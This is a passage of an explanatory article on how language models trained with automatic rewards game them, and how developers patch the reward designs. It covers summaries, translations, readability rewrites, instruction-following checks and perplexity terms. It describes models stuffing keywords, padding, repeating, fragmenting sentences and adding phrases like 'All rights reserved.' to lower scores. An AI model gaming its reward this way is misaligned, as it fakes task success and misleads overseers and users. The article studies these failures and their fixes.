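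Switching from the older system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. At the same rate, the additional 0.81 points of BLEU would have corresponded to a rise of about 0.14 in the human rating, but the rating fell by 0.02, which is practically no change.

The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests. Google's engineers note that 500 sentences is a small sample and that people may not notice a BLEU gain of 0.81. They list a mismatch between BLEU and real quality only as a third possible explanation. The ratings were also imperfect, since one French translation got full marks despite containing grammatical mistakes and changing the original's meaning. Still, the engineers doubted the benefit enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

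The steady average rating suggests that the translations didn't break down the way the summaries did. Google's system also combined the reward with likelihood, which Paulus and colleagues describe as similar to their own mixed objective.

### Lower reading grades without easier text

ROUGE and BLEU require some agreement with a reference. A readability formula doesn't use a reference, so its score is even easier to change. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) showed that it is easy to manipulate the output of then-recent text-simplification systems so that its Flesch-Kincaid grade improves dramatically while BLEU and SARI hardly change. SARI is a simplification metric that compares the output with both the original sentence and human-written simplifications.

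Splitting the harbour sentence at a comma lowered its grade but at least left two proper sentences. The formula gives the same credit for a full stop in the middle of a phrase. Take this sentence:

"The council will repair the old bridge before winter because heavy lorries have damaged its two stone supports."

It has 18 words and 27 syllables, which gives a grade of 7.02 + 17.70 − 15.59, or 9.1. Now put a full stop after every sixth word:

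"The council will repair the old. Bridge before winter because heavy lorries. Have damaged its two stone supports."

The average sentence length drops to six words and the grade to 4.5, although the text is now harder to read.

Other automatic metrics may not detect such edits, because the words and most of the word sequences stay the same. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend looking separately at the statistics that make up the grade, along with other statistics, to understand what a system has done. In the bridge example, an average of six words per sentence would immediately make a reader suspicious.

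Their experiments concern evaluation and don't show that a model in training would discover the same edits. But *Keep it Simple* (2021) uses the grade in training, as part of the score for how simple a model's output is.

### Repetition and padding

The summaries from 2017 contain little visible repetition, but not because of the reward. When Paulus and colleagues tested their models, they blocked any three-word sequence that had already appeared in the summary. Human-written summaries almost never repeat such a sequence, so this is a sensible precaution in a finished system, but it hides what the models learned in training.

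In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser on the same mixture of ROUGE-L and likelihood, with the same 0.9984 weight, but without the precaution against repetition. In its summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, 66.82 percent of the five-word sequences were repeats.

They also trained models on a semantic reward, which compares word meanings as represented by BERT, a 2018 language model. The figure was 22.03 percent with this reward alone and 50.41 percent with an equal blend of the two rewards. People who compared 500 pairs of summaries found the semantic-reward model more fluent than the ROUGE mixture in 54.0 percent of cases and less fluent in 31.7 percent.

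ROUGE penalizes repeated words no more than any other words that fail to match the reference. If the 50-word summary from the earlier example adds five repeated words and gains no matches, F falls from 0.400 to 40 ÷ 105, or 0.381. Five new words that add useful information but don't appear in the reference would lower F by the same amount.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the repetition came from the reward. Li, Lei and colleagues give no repetition rate for the model trained on likelihood alone, and recurrent summarisers of that period were already known for repetitive output. The semantic reward also didn't always produce less repetition. On a second dataset, with one-sentence summaries, the rate of repeated single words was 11.57 percent for the ROUGE mixture and 7.20 percent for the semantic reward alone, but 20.15 percent for the semantic reward combined with likelihood.

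Another of their results is a clearer sign of gaming. Training on ROUGE-L alone raised the ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the human summaries, from 29.46 to 33.89 on the news articles. But it lowered a BERT-based score for similarity in meaning from 62.77 to 60.11.

### Keyword stuffing and lost content

These summarisers and translators all predate modern chatbots, whose initial training makes them far more fluent, but similar failures have appeared in recent work on instruction following. Users often add requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum length or a word that must appear. Developers turn these checks into rewards, each based on whether a text statistic meets a threshold.

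Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models with GRPO on rewards built from text statistics. One prompt asked which price cut would bring the highest profit to a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan off the price. The prompt also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".

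The answer, a cut of 19.6 yuan for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan, takes a few lines of algebra. A model that had over-optimised the checks instead wrote the five required words in bold, over and over, with no mathematics. Enough repetition can satisfy every requirement that the program checks. This output combines keyword stuffing, padding and lost content.

The damage also shows in benchmark scores. Pyatkin and colleagues started from a version of Tülu 3, an open chatbot model with 8 billion parameters. IFEval tests 25 types of checkable requirement that were also used in training. IFBench, which they built for this study, tests 58 new types. AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to rate answers to general requests.

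| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on checks | Checks plus a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks taught the model a real skill, since it also got better at types of requirement it had never practised. But its general answers became much worse. When GPT-4.1 rated answers to the prompts with the extra requirements removed, it rated those from before the training higher. The trained model had learned to put the checkable requirements ahead of the task. Its abilities hadn't declined in general, since its score on a set of school-level maths problems only fell from 84.3 to 83.2.

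The last column shows an attempted fix. Any response that earned some reward from the checks got a bonus of 1 if a learned reward model rated it above a threshold, and lost 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the general quality, but only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench remained. Pyatkin and colleagues consider the combination a good balance. The figures could also mean that much of the improvement on the checks had come from making the answers worse.

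In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same kind of checks. A response scored 1.0 if it met every requirement in the prompt and 1/256 if it didn't. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, and the median length of answers to prompts outside the training set had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, it was 18. Some answers contained only the words or symbols the checks required. Others had section headings with nothing under them or repeated one phrase at length.

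The flower-shop answer was far too long and most of these were far too short, but in both cases the reward didn't check what the text said. If a prompt demands 972 words, any 972 words meet the requirement. Without a length requirement, extra text adds no reward and creates more chances to break a rule, which is probably why the answers shrank.

At step 180, 28.5 percent of all answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8, and this share rose to 38 percent by step 390. Some of these short answers may have been appropriate, since not every prompt calls for an essay. Goldstein and colleagues also trained the model on prompts whose reward included a model judge's verdict on the content, and none of the answers in that run were both that short and that highly rewarded. The judge alone doesn't explain the difference, because the prompts in that run asked for documents on encyclopedia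 topics, which produce longer answers. A further run, with prompts in the same style as the keyword training, also avoided the collapse, although its topics still differed.

Scores fell only slightly on benchmarks that the checks didn't cover. By step 180, the keyword-trained model's score had dropped from 39.2 to 37.4 on one outside test of instruction following and from 32.4 to 31.6 on another. Anyone who looked only at these averages could have missed how many answers had shrunk to almost nothing.

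A fluent answer can also leave out content. Ito and colleagues point out that comparing key expressions can't detect a negation that reverses the meaning.

### Stray symbols and repetition under a model judge

Rewards based on the whole text can also leave traces of gaming, though the known examples are milder. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In one version, a model judge scored each story against a fixed rubric (a list of criteria). In another, the judge compared stories in pairs, and training added a new criterion every 100 steps.

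A separate program measured how often the stories repeated sequences of words:

| Model | Repetition score (lower means less repetition) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 |
| Criteria introduced one at a time | 7.52 |

The fixed rubric increased repetition by about a fifth. Motwani and colleagues attribute this kind of increase to judges that are insensitive to repeated wording. Some stories also contained stray tokens that weren't English. One begins with a reporter who has covered small-town oddities "for", followed by a string of underscores and punctuation marks where the name of a newspaper or a number of years should be. The rest of the sentence is normal. Motwani and colleagues don't say how many stories had such faults.

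These defects are small compared with a page of looping keywords. That fits the difference in the rewards, since a judge that reads the story would detect a missing plot, but a keyword check would not. The stories had also improved in other respects. Another model, GPT-5.2, preferred the fixed-rubric version's stories to the untrained model's in 57.5 percent of comparisons.

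## Does adding or splitting statistics close the gaps?

Adding a statistic usually reduces the kind of gaming it measures, but the model often finds another kind. Splitting a combined score into separate rewards can also help, mainly because the developer can then give less weight to the part easiest to game. But in two studies that tested a reward piece by piece, much of the improvement came from parts that compare the text with the question or a reference answer.

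### A reward built up in four stages

In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) started with a reward for length, added features one at a time, and trained a model on each version. The models are now old (one starts from LLaMA 2, released in 2023), but few experiments show the effect of each addition so clearly.

The four rewards were:

- **Length:** words ÷ 100
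- **Length and variety:** (words ÷ 100) × (different three-word sequences ÷ all three-word sequences)
- **Length, variety and relevance:** the same product × relevance to the question
- **Full design:** the three-part product for open-ended questions, and variety × similarity to a reference answer for closed ones

The retrieval model Contriever turns the question and the response into lists of numbers, and the dot product of the two lists measures relevance. Similarity to a reference answer is computed the same way, then rescaled to the range of the length score. GPT-4 sorted the questions into open-ended ("How can I make a good first impression?") and closed ("What does a urologist do?"). Kim and Seo checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with about 83 percent.

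Kim and Seo trained for up to 5,000 steps using a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty throughout. Every 1,000 steps, a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters scored the responses to 805 prompts. They counted a design as a success if that score kept rising along with the proxy reward.

When the reward used length alone, the separate score rose for about 1,000 steps and then fell steadily, while the proxy reward kept rising. On one of the two datasets, training also broke down towards the end. Singhal and colleagues had earlier found length alone to be an effective reward, but Kim and Seo point out that those earlier runs lasted at most 400 steps. Adding variety made the eventual fall much smaller. Adding relevance removed the fall on one dataset but not the other. Only the full design raised the separate score throughout training on both datasets, although it started more slowly.

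For the model that started from LLaMA 2, the responses changed as follows:

| Reward | Average tokens | Repetition of four-word sequences | Relevant sentences | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% | 15.9% |
| Length | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% | 16.9% |
| Length and variety | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% | 20.3% |
| Length, variety and relevance | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% | 23.2% |
| Full design | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% | 23.4% |

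GPT-4 judged how relevant each sentence was. It also compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share it preferred to the older model's. When asked why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving, the length-only model gave a reasonable answer and then repeated a paragraph about turkeys also being popular at Christmas.

### Why each addition left something open

A text of N words has N − 2 three-word sequences, so with the variety ratio the reward is (N ÷ 100) × (different sequences ÷ (N − 2)). N and N − 2 almost cancel, which leaves roughly the number of different sequences divided by 100.

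A 100-word answer with no repeated sequences scores 1.00 under both a pure length reward and the product. Writing it out twice raises the length reward to 2.00 but the product only to 1.01. Adding 100 new words doubles both scores, even if the new words are irrelevant. Kim and Seo added the relevance term because they saw the product version generate a lot of off-topic content. The product barely rewards repetition but doesn't penalize it, which may be why repetition stayed at 0.17, more than three times its starting level.

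Multiplying the statistics keeps two good scores from making up for a bad one as easily as they do in an average. The candidate from the first section that scored 1, 1 and 0.25 has an average of 0.75 but a product of 0.25. This protection is weaker when one factor has no upper limit. Under the three-part product, a response that is twice as long and half as relevant gets the same reward.

The model trained on length, variety and relevance could also give more answers than a closed question called for. When asked for three antonyms of "laureating", it listed at least seven words. The words are all different and on topic, so each one raises the reward. The model trained on the full design listed three.

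### What the full design repaired

The damage from padding shows most clearly in a second set of runs, which began from a different model. Kim and Seo tested these models on 119 language tasks, using ROUGE-L to compare each response with a reference answer:

| Reward | Relevant sentences | Win rate | Task score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.2% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | 64.5% | 24.1% | 7.4 |
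| Length and variety | 81.3% | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length, variety and relevance | 84.8% | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Full design | 86.4% | 37.2% | 34.9 |

Training on length lowered the task score by 27.5 points. Adding variety, the only other text statistic, recovered 5.7 of those points. Adding relevance recovered another 9.5, and adding a separate reward for closed questions recovered the remaining 12.3. Some of the original loss may come from padding around correct answers, since ROUGE-L falls when a response contains extra words.

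Measured by win rate, however, the variety ratio produced nearly all the improvement, and the full design did worse than length and variety alone. GPT-4's judgments may simply reflect a bias toward longer answers, which Kim and Seo acknowledge in model judges. Whether the last stage improved the model therefore depends on whether its users want essays or short, exact answers.

The questions also have to be labeled correctly as open or closed. When Kim and Seo assigned the labels at random, the task score dropped from 34.9 to 28.4 and the win rate from 37.2 to 34.8 percent. The labels describe the question, so they can't be derived from word counts in the response.

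A response can also score well on the separate reward model and still do the task badly, since training directly on that model's score cut the task score to 17.3. Scores rose steadily under the full design, but in longer runs with two stronger models they levelled off after about 5,000 steps, or 2,000 for the larger model, and often fluctuated. Every run had a KL penalty, so the experiment can't show how the full design would behave without one. At the strength used, the penalty didn't prevent the length-only model from gaming its reward.

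### Repetition penalties

Developers still use the ratio of different to total three-word sequences. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, subtracts a penalty instead of multiplying:

penalty = 1 − (different three-word sequences ÷ all three-word sequences)

In this version, repetition directly lowers the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, calls repetition the classic way to game rewards for length, keywords or format. It recommends combining a repetition penalty with a stronger KL penalty and a cap on the reward for extra length.

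The best evidence that such penalties work comes from mathematical reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model based on both the correctness of its answer and the length of its reasoning. They penalized wrong answers less when the reasoning was longer, to encourage the model to keep working on hard problems. After enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. Penalizing repeated sequences improved results on several benchmarks and shortened the reasoning. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response, presumably because the model could then learn which words were penalized.

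The right strength for a penalty varies, however. Yeo and colleagues found that when the model got few answers right, the reward pushed harder towards length and they needed a stronger penalty. Too strong a penalty also does harm. *HAPO* (2025), a method for making mathematical reasoning more concise, tested adding a penalty for repeated three-token sequences. Responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9 percent on three maths tests. A solution often has to repeat an expression from one line to the next, and a simple count penalises this repetition just as it would a loop.

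Models trained with a length reward don't always keep repeating themselves. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained on the format and length of maths solutions repeated itself a lot early in training, mostly by writing the command that marks a final answer over and over. The repetition dropped sharply after about 15 steps and stayed low. But *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, was given a repetition penalty after length rewards had led it to repeat phrases.

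### Splitting a readability formula

A combined score can hide which of its parts a model is exploiting. Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to rewrite research abstracts for people without a college degree. They first rewarded a low Automated Readability Index, or ARI, a US school grade calculated from characters instead of syllables:

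ARI = 4.71 × (characters ÷ words) + 0.5 × (words ÷ sentences) − 21.43

Training was unstable. In early experiments the abstracts often collapsed into very short summaries, sometimes a single sentence, and the more usable versions still contained many technical terms. Wang and colleagues then rewarded words and sentences separately:

reward = 4.0 × word accessibility − w × mean sentence length

Word accessibility is the natural logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words of English Wikipedia, averaged over the text. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, which makes "big" about 90 times as common. For w, the weight on sentence length, they report four values from 0.05 to 0.2. The table compares the models on 200 test abstracts:

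| Training | ARI | Words per sentence | Characters per word | Word accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 11.9 |
| ARI reward | 12.6 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Separate rewards, w = 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Separate rewards, w = 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 12.4 |

The original abstracts in the collection average 18.9, so the best model lowers the reading level by about six grades. Its ARI score is nearly the same as that of the model trained on ARI, but more of its improvement comes from shorter words. By the ARI formula, the model trained on ARI gained about 2.1 grades from shorter sentences and 0.9 from shorter words. With separate rewards and a w of 0.2, the gains were about 1.5 and 1.4.

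Only the separate rewards clearly made the vocabulary more familiar. They raised accessibility from 11.9 to 12.4, which means the words were about 1.6 times as common. The ARI reward raised it by 0.1, which was not statistically significant. For a reader who doesn't know the jargon, familiar vocabulary matters more than the grade level.

It is less clear that splitting the formula caused this. ARI is already a weighted sum of a word statistic and a sentence statistic, and so is the new reward. Wang and colleagues changed two things at once. They replaced word length with word frequency, and they made the weight on sentence length much smaller relative to the weight on words. With w at 0.2, cutting one word from the average sentence raises the reward as much as making the words 5 percent more common. When they raised w to 0.5, training collapsed within a few hundred steps, much as it had with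 ARI. The split was useful because it let them reduce the weight on sentence length.

### New phrases at the end of the abstract

The separate rewards also led to a new form of gaming. Some rewritten abstracts ended with "All rights reserved." or "(show more)", phrases that the model hadn't added before reinforcement learning. Adding "All rights reserved." to an abstract of five 20-word sentences makes six sentences and 103 words, which lowers the average sentence length from 20 words to 17.2. That is about as large as the drop in average sentence length between the starting model and the best one, but only a minority of the abstracts had such endings.

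These phrases became more common as training continued, and with w at 0.5 they appeared within the first few hundred steps. Wang and colleagues noticed that the spread of word accessibility between the sentences of an abstract tended to exceed about 0.6 when the phrases began to accumulate. They added this spread to the reward as a third statistic, with limited success. They suspect the signal was too indirect for the model to learn from.

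They protected quality by stopping training early. For each run, they tracked the statistics on a separate set of abstracts and kept the version of the model from just before the readability score and the spread between sentences began to change rapidly. Three authors rated ten abstracts from each model. They found the language generally good and no invented facts, but ten abstracts per model is a small sample, and they didn't calculate how often the raters agreed. In less formal checks of models trained for longer, they found unsupported content. The published scores therefore show how good the text can be when someone stops training in time.

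Later work on simplification has added rewards for content. *Right at My Level* (2026) rewards vocabulary, preserved meaning and coherence separately. Its vocabulary reward is the share of content words in the simplified text that are at or below the reader's level, minus the same share in the original. If simplification raises that share from 60 to 85 percent, the reward is 0.25. A text of easy but unrelated words would score even higher on vocabulary, so the reward for preserved meaning has to prevent it.

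### Style checks written by a language model

A developer can also leave the choice of statistics to a language model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, gave GPT-4o-mini a reference answer for each training prompt and asked it to write three to six short Python functions. Each function checks a measurable feature of style, such as whether the word count is close to the reference's or whether the answer uses bullet points. GPT-4o-mini also assigns the checks weights that add up to 1. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a response fails only the third check, its style reward is 0.8.

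The other half of the reward concerns content. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points of an answer and picks keywords for each from the reference. For each key point, the score is:

longest series of keywords that both texts share in the same order ÷ number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more

If the reference uses four keywords once each, a response that uses them in the same order scores 4 ÷ 4, or 1. A response that contains that sequence three times has 12 keyword occurrences and scores 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33. A simpler rule that only checks which keywords appear would give both full marks.

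Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,000 prompts. They then changed or removed parts of the reward and compared the average scores on five benchmarks of general instruction following, most of them rated by another language model:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Full reward | 31.1 |
| Equal weights for the style checks | 29.9 |
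| Content only | 28.3 |
| Style checks only | 18.1 |
| Full reward, but with the simpler keyword rule | 17.8 |

Adding the style checks to the content reward raised the score by 2.8 points, and adding the content reward to the style checks raised it by 13. A learned reward model gave 28.8 and a BLEU reward gave 23.8. Writing the checks and keywords for all 10,000 prompts cost about $21, so this is a cheap way to get a better reward than any fixed set of counts.

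The simpler keyword rule did no better than leaving content out of the reward. The model wrote very long answers to mention more keywords. Many of the style checks presumably covered length, but failing one check loses only part of one half of the reward, and the extra keywords can make up for it.

Under the ordered rule, a response could still put the right keywords in the right order, fill the space between them with meaningless words, and pass every check on length and layout. Jiang and colleagues don't report any output like that, and answers under the full reward became shorter after an initial rise. But they trained for a single pass through the prompts, which is an easier test than a longer run. They also kept a KL penalty and started from a model that already wrote readable text.

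### Adding the right statistics in advance

In most of these cases, the developers saw the failure before they added the patch. Kim and Seo turned to the variety ratio after length alone had produced repetition in a preliminary study. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the spread between sentences because they had read abstracts that ended with copyright notices. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trains a model to name emotions, rewarded matches with a list of correct words and ignored extra synonyms. The model began to produce long lists of emotions, so the developers multiplied the reward by a penalty for long lists.

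Developers can foresee some failures by studying the formula or reading about earlier cases. *RLDE* (2026), a method for editing documents, combines readability, grammar and perplexity, then subtracts penalties for changing the meaning or making the text much shorter. It penalizes shortening because deleting text is a known way to raise a readability score. This approach works for failures that someone has already described. It would have been harder to predict that a reward for short sentences and common words would produce copyright notices.

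Another option is to select statistics by how well they agree with a broader measure of quality. *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of answers from its starting model and counted how often each candidate reward disagreed with a general reward model. It kept the candidate that disagreed least and applied it only to answers the general model rated highly, roughly the top 30 percent. For long answers to questions, that candidate was a measure of factual accuracy.

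They also tried the number of tokens as the extra reward. The resulting answers won 51.7 percent of comparisons with answers from models trained on other extra rewards when judged by the general reward model, but only 44.8 percent when judged by GPT-3.5. Checking agreement on the starting model's answers can rule out some poor statistics, but it has the weakness Lamparth and colleagues found in any check on a fixed collection of texts.

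Recent results suggest that adding more checks of the same kind won't solve the problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models in five settings on prompts with up to five code-checked requirements each. The average score for meeting these requirements rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the models had already met the requirements before training. Each added requirement gave the program something else to count, but none measured whether the response answered the question. A simple attempt to fill that gap added a bonus for text to which the starting model assigned high probability, but this replaced one failure with another. In the smallest model, the average response grew from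 152 tokens under the checks alone to 1,677, much of it repetition.

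## What does a perplexity term add, and where does it fail?

A perplexity term adds a check on word order and grammar, which word and punctuation counts don't measure. It lowers the reward for shuffled sentences and most fragments. But perplexity measures how predictable a text is, so the term also favours loops, padding and stock phrases over good writing that uses unusual words.

### What a frozen language model supplies

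The perplexity term comes from a language model whose parameters stay fixed while another model trains. In the harbour sentence from the first section, "harbour" is fairly likely after "the two boys walked back to the". In the shuffled version, "walked" follows "to stopped, rain their", and hardly any word is likely after that, so the shuffled version has a much higher perplexity.

In an early experiment, described in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network to write questions about Wikipedia passages. They measured the perplexity of its questions with a second network, trained on more than 80,000 human-written questions. For one passage, "the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what?" had a perplexity of 775, because people rarely put "what" at the end of a question. "What was the name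 of the library that was listed on the grainger market?" had a perplexity of 73.2. Yet a question-answering system found the intended answer from the first question and not from the second.

A perplexity term covers only part of what the counts omit. With "before" and "after" swapped, the medical leaflet is still ordinary English, so its perplexity would be close to the original's.

Studies disagree on how well perplexity matches people's judgements of fluency. In *ContextBench* (2025), five people rated 80 passages from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (natural). Their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity with its sign reversed. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reports only limited correlations between GPT-2's perplexity and human fluency ratings. Part of the difference is probably because the ContextBench passages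 covered the whole range from incoherent to natural, and separating gibberish from English is much easier than ranking two grammatical sentences.

### Turning perplexity into a reward

Developers use perplexity (PPL) in four main forms:

- negative perplexity: −PPL
- average log-likelihood: the mean log probability per token, which equals −ln PPL
- a score relative to a source text: 1 − (source's average log-likelihood − output's average log-likelihood) ÷ λ, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1
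- a clipped score: 1 − (PPL − 1) ÷ (maximum PPL − 1), with a floor of 0

Yuan and colleagues used the first form. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses it, steering text towards fluency with negative perplexity under GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019. The third form comes from *Keep it Simple*, with λ set at 1.3. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) use the fourth in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, with a maximum of 120, 300 or 500 depending on the task.

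Here is what each form gives for the same five outputs, if the source text has a perplexity of 20 and the clipped score has a maximum of 120:

| Output's perplexity | Negative perplexity | Average log-likelihood | Relative to source | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −2.30 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 20 | −20 | −3.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 40 | −40 | −3.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 80 | −80 | −4.38 | 0 | 0.34 |
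| 160 | −160 | −5.08 | 0 | 0 |

When negative perplexity is used as a reward term, lowering perplexity from 160 to 80 adds 80 points, while lowering it from 20 to 10 adds only 10, so the worst outputs dominate training. One question with a perplexity of 775 could outweigh every other part of the reward. Average log-likelihood removes this imbalance because each halving of perplexity adds the same 0.69.

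The relative score reaches 0 when the output's perplexity is about 3.7 times the source's (e^1.3 ≈ 3.7). It has two further advantages. It partly cancels out the effect of rare names in the source, which raise the perplexity of both texts, and it stops increasing once the output is as predictable as the source.

The clipped score has no such stopping point and keeps rising as perplexity falls to 1, where the frozen model is certain of every token. Clipping only limits the penalty for very high perplexity. It also means that lowering perplexity from 1,300 to 130 doesn't improve the score, since both values score 0.

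Bounding the reward doesn't remove the incentive to produce extreme values either. *Know When to Explore* (2025) uses a related reward, the model's certainty about its own answer, and rescales it to between 0 and 1 within each group of responses to discourage extreme log probabilities. But the most certain response in the group still gets the highest score.

### Adding scores and multiplying them

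Developers have to choose how to combine the fluency term with the statistics. Suppose a readable text and a set of fragments get these invented scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Style | Fluency | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Fragments | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

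The readable text scores higher when the weights are equal, but the fragments score higher when style has a weight of 0.7. Their gain of 0.4 in style then adds 0.28 to the total, while their loss of 0.8 in fluency subtracts only 0.24. The fragments score higher here whenever style has more than two-thirds of the total weight. If the style score has no upper limit, as with a reward for length, a large enough style score can outweigh the fluency term at any fixed weight.

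The same thing can happen with published weights. In one of Zhou and Van de Cruys's tasks, the model must write a sentence that contains ten given keywords. Half the reward is 1 or 0, depending on whether all ten appear, and the other half is the clipped perplexity score. A bare list of the ten words scores at least 0.5 however unnatural it is, while a fluent sentence with a perplexity of 30 that misses one keyword scores 0.38. A sentence with all ten keywords and a perplexity of 56 scores 0.77, which is better than the list. But until the model finds such a sentence, it gets more reward for the list than for a fluent sentence that misses a keyword.

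As with the statistics in the previous section, multiplying the scores makes it harder for a high score to offset a very low one. But a weight no longer changes how much a score matters relative to the others, since multiplying one factor by 3 only triples every reward. A developer who wants fluency to matter more has to raise its score to a power instead.

A product can also leave the model with nothing to learn from, because training can't favor any candidate in a group if they all score 0. In the keyword task, the list and the sentence with nine keywords would both score 0, because each fails completely on one factor.

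Weighted sums therefore remain common. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained models to change the sentiment of reviews or the formality of answers. They weighted style at 2.0, content preservation at 1.0 and fluency at 0.5. The fluency reward for each token was its probability under a frozen language model.

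When Upadhyay and colleagues trained their strongest initial model, people's ratings of its fluency on the reviews rose from 3.87 to 4.64 out of 5. They also trained a model that initially only copied its input. Its copies of human sentences were rated 4.67 for fluency, but its rating fell to 3.52 after training as it learned to change the style. The summed reward allowed the model to lose fluency in exchange for a change in style. They set the reward weights by hand and didn't train a version without the fluency reward, so the experiment can't show how much that reward protected the text.

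### Keep it Simple

*Keep it Simple*, by Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, gives a detailed test of a reward that multiplies its component scores. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small model by current standards, to simplify paragraphs from news articles. Training compared eight simplified versions of each paragraph with one another, much as GRPO does.

The total reward was the product of scores for simplicity, fluency and preserved content, but it was set to 0 if the output failed either of two checks. The output had to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the original, and it could not name a person, place or organisation that was not in the original.

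Simplicity had two targets, one for the Flesch-Kincaid grade and one for word frequency. Laban and colleagues set both by studying 40,000 pairs of paragraphs from Newsela, a project in which educators rewrite news for different school grades. They first asked for a drop of four grades from every paragraph. The pairs showed that hard paragraphs usually drop further than easy ones, so the final target depends on the original grade, F:

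- below grade 4: a drop of 0.1
- from grade 4 to below 12: a drop of 0.5 × F − 1.9
- from grade 12: a drop of 0.8 × F − 5.6

A paragraph at grade 8 should therefore drop by 2.1 grades, and one at grade 14 by 5.6. The score measures how close the output comes to its target.

For word frequency, a program takes the average Zipf value of the words the model inserted and subtracts the average for the words it deleted. The target for this difference is 0.4, the median for the Newsela pairs:

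word score = 1 − |difference − 0.4| ÷ 0.4, with a floor of 0

At the target, new words are about 2.5 times as common as the ones they replace. A difference of 0.3 scores 0.75. If the model only replaces "vigorous" (3.54) with "strong" (5.23), the difference is 1.69, which overshoots the target and scores 0.

To measure how much content the simplified version preserves, another model reads it and tries to fill in blanks that cover about 40 percent of the words in the original.

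The fluency score has two parts. The first is the relative language-model score, with λ set to 1.3 so that the Newsela simplifications average 0.9. The second is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a paragraph is an original article rather than the model's output. Laban and colleagues added it because the language model is fixed, and the model in training can learn to exploit its flaws, for example by changing the capitalisation. They reset and retrained the discriminator after every 2,000 new examples so that it could learn to detect the latest exploits.

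Without the fluency score, the model produced fragments, and the average sentence length fell from 18 words to fewer than three. For an original about a Mars rover that "just celebrated a major milestone", the output begins "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of." Most of the output's words still come from the original, in the same order, so the result can score highly on both the readability formula and the content check.

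The automatic measures preferred the broken model:

| Training | SARI | BLEU | Outputs with a lower Lexile grade | Preserved content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 0.636 |
| No fluency score | 0.718 | 0.611 | 95% | 0.901 |

The fragments scored better on Lexile, a readability measure not used in training, and on every other measure in the table. Laban and colleagues attribute these results to the model stringing together high-scoring phrases. Adding Lexile, SARI or BLEU to the reward would not have revealed the problem.

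However, they removed both parts of the fluency score, the frozen language model and the discriminator, at once. The comparison shows that some fluency score was necessary, but not how much each part contributed.

### Did readers benefit?

Laban and colleagues also tested whether the simplified articles helped people. Participants on a crowdsourcing site each read four short news articles and answered five multiple-choice questions about each. They had to try again until every answer was correct. The table gives average times for 244 submissions:

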